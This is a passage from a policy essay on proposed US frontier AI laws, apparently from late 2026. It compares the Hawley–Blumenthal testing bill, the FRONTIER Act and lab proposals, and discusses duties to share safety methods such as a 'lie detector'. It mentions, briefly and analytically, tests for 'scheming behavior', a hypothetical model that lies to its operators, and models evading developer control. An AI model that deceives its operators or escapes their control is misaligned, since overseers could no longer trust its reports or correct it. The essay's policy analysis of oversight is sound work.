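In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the stricter testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part and, on request, supply the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

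The tests would cover "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives the people who design or operate it, as the lying model in the earlier example does. The bill requires labs to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so the lab could release its model even after terrible results. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

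The department could end up holding every leading lab's weights, but the bill has no clause protecting them. Under *Monsanto*, the lack of such a clause would weaken a lab's claim to compensation if the government disclosed its secrets.

### The FRONTIER Act

The other main bill began as part of a larger plan, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published as a draft in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the 269-page draft covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The draft was controversial partly because of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last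 three years.

In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on frontier AI alone, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years must also publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
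- A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period must also hire a licensed assessor, which sees unredacted records and reports to Commerce at least every six months.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, more than a fifth of the average yearly revenue of the smallest company in the top group.

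The FRONTIER Act counts theft of model weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody gets hurt, which fills a gap in California's SB 53. A model's lies in tests designed to provoke them still don't count. But the licensed assessor could examine the lab's lie detector and judge whether it works, including on models that the lab uses only internally.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The lab could get a hearing at the department within weeks, but courts normally could not review the first order until a final order replaced it. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk.

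If Commerce and the largest labs used all the time allowed, the first assessor would start at least 18 months after the act passed. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the labs then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor.

### What happens to the bills now?

Neither bill had passed either chamber by early December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the Hawley and Blumenthal bill since the day they introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

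Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may cooperate after seeing "the consequences of their inaction". Stanton (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

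Investigations could produce information sooner than a new law could. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democratic committee chairs will gain subpoena power in January.

### What companies and campaigners have proposed

In October 2026 Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department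 would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could give the order itself.

Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. In the summer, export controls shut down two of its most advanced models after what Politico described as a whirlwind of phone calls between officials and company executives. But a judge would need time to understand the evidence, and a model already attacking computer networks could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

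In September, OpenAI published its own request to Congress for common testing protocols, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and monitoring for misaligned behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It also wants labs to evaluate a model's alignment before releasing it. That requirement would apply directly to the lying model, though its effect would depend on how much lying the rules allowed.

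Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, proposed in October that labs disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would let officials look more closely at the question METR studied at Anthropic.

Dario Amodei's five principles of November 2026 go furthest. In Stanton's account, labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and officials could block releases and internal use through a defined administrative process. Evaluators would work inside every lab. A much stronger model could not help build its successor until a waiting period had passed, and another rule would moderate the whole industry's pace.

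A legal limit on the pace of AI development would also avoid the antitrust problem that companies could face if they agreed among themselves to slow down. In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company of illegally coordinating a slowdown.

| Proposal | What labs must do | Who receives it | Enforcement | Protection for secrets |
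|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Join a testing programme and supply code, data and weights on request | Energy Department | No release without taking part; at least $1 million a day | No specific clause |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish reports, disclose incidents and hire auditors or assessors | The public, Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Redactions in public versions; assessors' reports exempt from public records requests |
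| Anthropic's draft bill | Publish reports, disclose incidents and admit registered evaluators | The public and Commerce | A federal judge can halt a model | Anthropic's earlier framework would give security details only to an agency |
| OpenAI's request | Follow common test rules, report incidents and evaluate alignment | Independent assessors and, presumably, an agency | No release before the alignment evaluation | Left to Congress |
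| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Disclose how they use AI in research | Federal government | Needs a law | Important, because this information could help rivals |
| Amodei's five principles | Assess risks, accept tests and embedded evaluators, and limit their speed | Evaluators and regulators | Government can block release or internal use | Sensitive details go to evaluators or regulators |

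The Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring labs to share safety research. The Energy Department would have to use its test data to develop recommended containment and mitigation strategies, which it could presumably send to every lab. But these strategies would reflect the department's own conclusions rather than the labs' methods.

### A joint public laboratory

Some researchers would rather have governments do the research together and publish it. They often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines too expensive for any one of them. Gary Marcus proposed a similar organisation for AI in 2017. In 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and several colleagues outlined an international "AI Safety Project" that would work on leading companies' models. They warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from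 the companies, and that the companies might refuse access to protect their secrets.

CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A joint AI laboratory with the same rule would have to share its research, though the rule would not cover research done elsewhere. This would avoid two problems with requiring companies to share: the laboratory would lose no sales when others used its lie detector, and governments would owe nobody compensation.

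Money is a bigger obstacle to a joint laboratory. CERN's budget is well over a billion Swiss francs a year, while the FRONTIER Act's top group starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A laboratory with CERN's budget would struggle to train its own frontier models. It could study open-weight models, but it would need access to the newest closed models if deception appeared only in those. A joint laboratory therefore works better alongside a testing duty than in place of one.

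### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators could help enforce a sharing duty as well as a testing duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes evaluators who would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

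Bank supervisors work for the government, and the law protects their access and punishes them for leaking what they learn. Anthropic chose its evaluators, and it can end the arrangement because it is voluntary. A compulsory arrangement would help, especially if a regulator appointed the evaluators and decided how long they stayed. Rotating the evaluators regularly would also help, since people who spend years in one company's offices may come to see its problems the way its managers do.

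Evaluators inside the lab could support a sharing duty because, unlike outside officials, they would see the lie detector soon after it started working. They could then tell a public institute that it was worth sharing. That would make it harder for the lab to hide the method in a product team or describe it too vaguely for anyone to use. The evaluators should not pass the method to rivals themselves, because labs would hide their best work from anyone who might.

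### What counts as safety research?

The FRONTIER Act would let a lab redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from public reports. The lie detector is such a mechanism, so a lab could withhold information that a sharing duty is meant to spread. Congress would have to change that clause or create a separate, confidential route for sharing.

A definition of safety research based on purpose, such as "research intended to make models safer", would be easy to abuse. A lab could avoid sharing a valuable method by calling it product development, and an ambitious official could demand almost any training secret because nearly everything in training affects safety. A list of what labs must share would be clearer, and could include test questions, reports of flaws and accounts of failed methods, but exclude model weights and customer data.

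Methods need another rule, because a list can't name methods that nobody has invented yet. The duty could cover any method that a lab relies on when it tells a regulator that a model is safe enough. For example, a lab that cites its lie detector in a risk assessment would have to share it. If the lab kept the detector secret as a product feature, regulators would ignore it when judging the model. Some labs would accept a worse assessment to keep a method secret.

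### Who decides what to pass on?

A public institute could read each method a lab submits and choose whether to send it to every lab, send it only to labs with good security, or keep it confidential. The lab should not have the final say on whether its method is too dangerous to share, because it profits from secrecy. Rivals can't decide either, since they would have to see the method first.

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, each copy of a safety method does 1 unit of good. Half of all methods also do 0.2 units of harm per copy through capability spillover, and the other half do 1.4 units.

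- If labs share everything, the average gain is 0.2 per copy.
- If the institute passes on only the safer half, the average gain over all methods doubles to 0.4.
- If the institute misjudges a third of each kind, the gain falls back to 0.2, and the filter has achieved nothing.

The institute needs staff who understand the methods about as well as the labs do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier OpenAI plan for describing preemption in detail while leaving the measurement methods and assessor institutions for others to build. A sharing duty could have the same gap if Congress passed it without also providing for a capable institute.

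CAISI has relevant experience, but it would need more of the independence that helped ECHA and NASA earn trust. Any institute would hold many labs' unpublished methods in one place, so it would need security at least as good as the labs' own.

### Delay and payment

A warning about a flaw that attackers could exploit should reach other labs within days, even if the public hears later. For a new safety method, the law could give the inventor a period of exclusive use, as American pesticide law does. This can be an expensive way to protect the inventor, though it sounds fair.

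In the earlier example with five labs, sharing a method brings four rivals 24 and costs the inventor 8 in lost sales. Suppose both amounts accumulate evenly over two years. A six-month delay then saves the inventor 2 but costs the rivals 6. If the inventor shared immediately and the rivals paid it 2, the inventor would be just as well off as with the delay and the rivals would be 4 better off. Delay makes more sense when the worry is spillover, because a hint about training may be worth much less to a competitor after six months. But a lie detector may also be less useful by then if models have changed.

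Payment could cover both the research cost and the lost sales:

1. The method cost 10 to develop, so each of the four rivals pays 2 towards it, and the inventor bears the last 2.
2. Each rival also pays 2 towards the 8 in lost sales.
3. Each rival has now paid 4 for something worth 6, so it gains 2.
4. The inventor gets 6 from using the method and 16 from its rivals, and subtracts 10 for research and 8 for sales. It ends up 4 ahead.

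Without sharing, the inventor would have been 4 behind and would probably not have developed the method. A duty to share could therefore increase safety research if inventors are paid, but might reduce it if they are not. The lost sales would be hard to estimate, and an inventor would always claim a large figure. Arbitrators could settle disputes over the price, but rivals should get the method while they wait for a decision. Rivals should pay only for the methods they use, because otherwise labs would have a reason to submit worthless ones.

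### Protection for people who report

The FRONTIER Act would protect its licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. It has no clause protecting lab employees who report a danger. That seems backwards, since an employee is more likely to know about a problem first and has a job to lose. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, and California already does.

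Companies need a different kind of protection. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence in court but let them prove the same facts from the lab's other records. A customer misled by the lying model could still sue, but the lab would not make its position worse by warning others. Wider immunity would go too far. Amodei also argues that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage and strongly agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

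### Small developers and open weights

The two bills treat small developers differently. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a large enough model, so a university group that downloaded one and retrained it heavily for others to use could face the same minimum fine as Google. The FRONTIER Act applies its expensive duties only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion.

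Its thresholds are also flawed because Commerce could raise them but not lower them, even though labs keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests a threshold of 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in both bills, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue unless they spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A sharing duty could follow the same pattern, requiring only large labs to contribute research but allowing smaller ones to receive it.

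Open-weight models need separate rules because nobody can recall them after release. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill counts publishing the weights as a release, so testing would have to come first. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would also cover modified versions of a model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the model.

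Open-weight developers should still receive tests and warnings, since their users need protection too. Sharing confidential training methods with them is harder, because outsiders who study the published weights might work out how the developer used those methods.

### Foreign labs

Both bills could apply to a foreign lab that offers its models in the United States. A Chinese lab would probably leave the American market rather than give the Energy Department its weights, and its open models would remain available online. A testing requirement can therefore keep a foreign company's products out of American businesses more easily than it can reveal how dangerous they are.

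Congress would also have to decide whether foreign labs could receive American research. Amodei wants strong protection for "algorithmic secrets" so that regulation does not help China catch up. Sharing makes those secrets harder to protect. If a spy has a 5 percent chance of stealing a method from any one lab in a year, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 23 percent when five equally secure labs have it. The added risk hardly matters for a set of test questions, but it might be reason enough not to share a method with large spillover.

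Allied governments could exchange methods through their institutes. A British or French lab would then receive them from its own government under agreed security rules. Exchanges with China could be limited to verification methods and reporting standards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that limits on the pace of development may have to start in the US before any international agreement. Starting in the US would also suit a sharing requirement, because American officials would find its mistakes while fewer countries had the results.

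### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, when he argued that state AI rules were hurting start-ups. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Stanciuc is similarly wary of OpenAI's request and observes that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

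Amodei replies that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies", because one careless company can endanger everyone. Anthropic has also accepted some delays that no law yet requires. It postponed training its next model from November to January, and it waits 14 days before letting a new model work on improving future ones. Anthropic can end these delays whenever it likes. A law that imposed similar delays on its rivals would also remove its disadvantage, so accepting them voluntarily doesn't prove that its motives are pure.

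The thresholds are a better answer to the claim about start-ups. A company that has spent $200 million on AI would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's audits and assessments, and most start-ups never train a model large enough to trigger even its basic duties. Small companies could still suffer indirectly if the largest labs wrote the technical standards that customers came to expect from every company.

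Some clauses in Anthropic's draft look favourable to labs. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Only one court could stop a model, and the federal law would override some state laws. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. Congress could keep the evaluations and drop the clauses that favour labs. For example, it could collect a fee from each lab and have a regulator choose and pay the evaluator.

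A sharing duty is harder to describe as regulatory capture because it would take something valuable from the leading labs. Their proposals omit such a duty, as Sacks's theory would predict, although a sincere fear of capability spillover would also explain the omission. But if the duty let only the five largest labs exchange methods, it would give them a joint advantage over everyone else, much as the car makers' agreement on pollution patents allegedly did. Congress could avoid this by admitting any developer that met the security rules and paid its share, though each new member would increase the risk of leaks.
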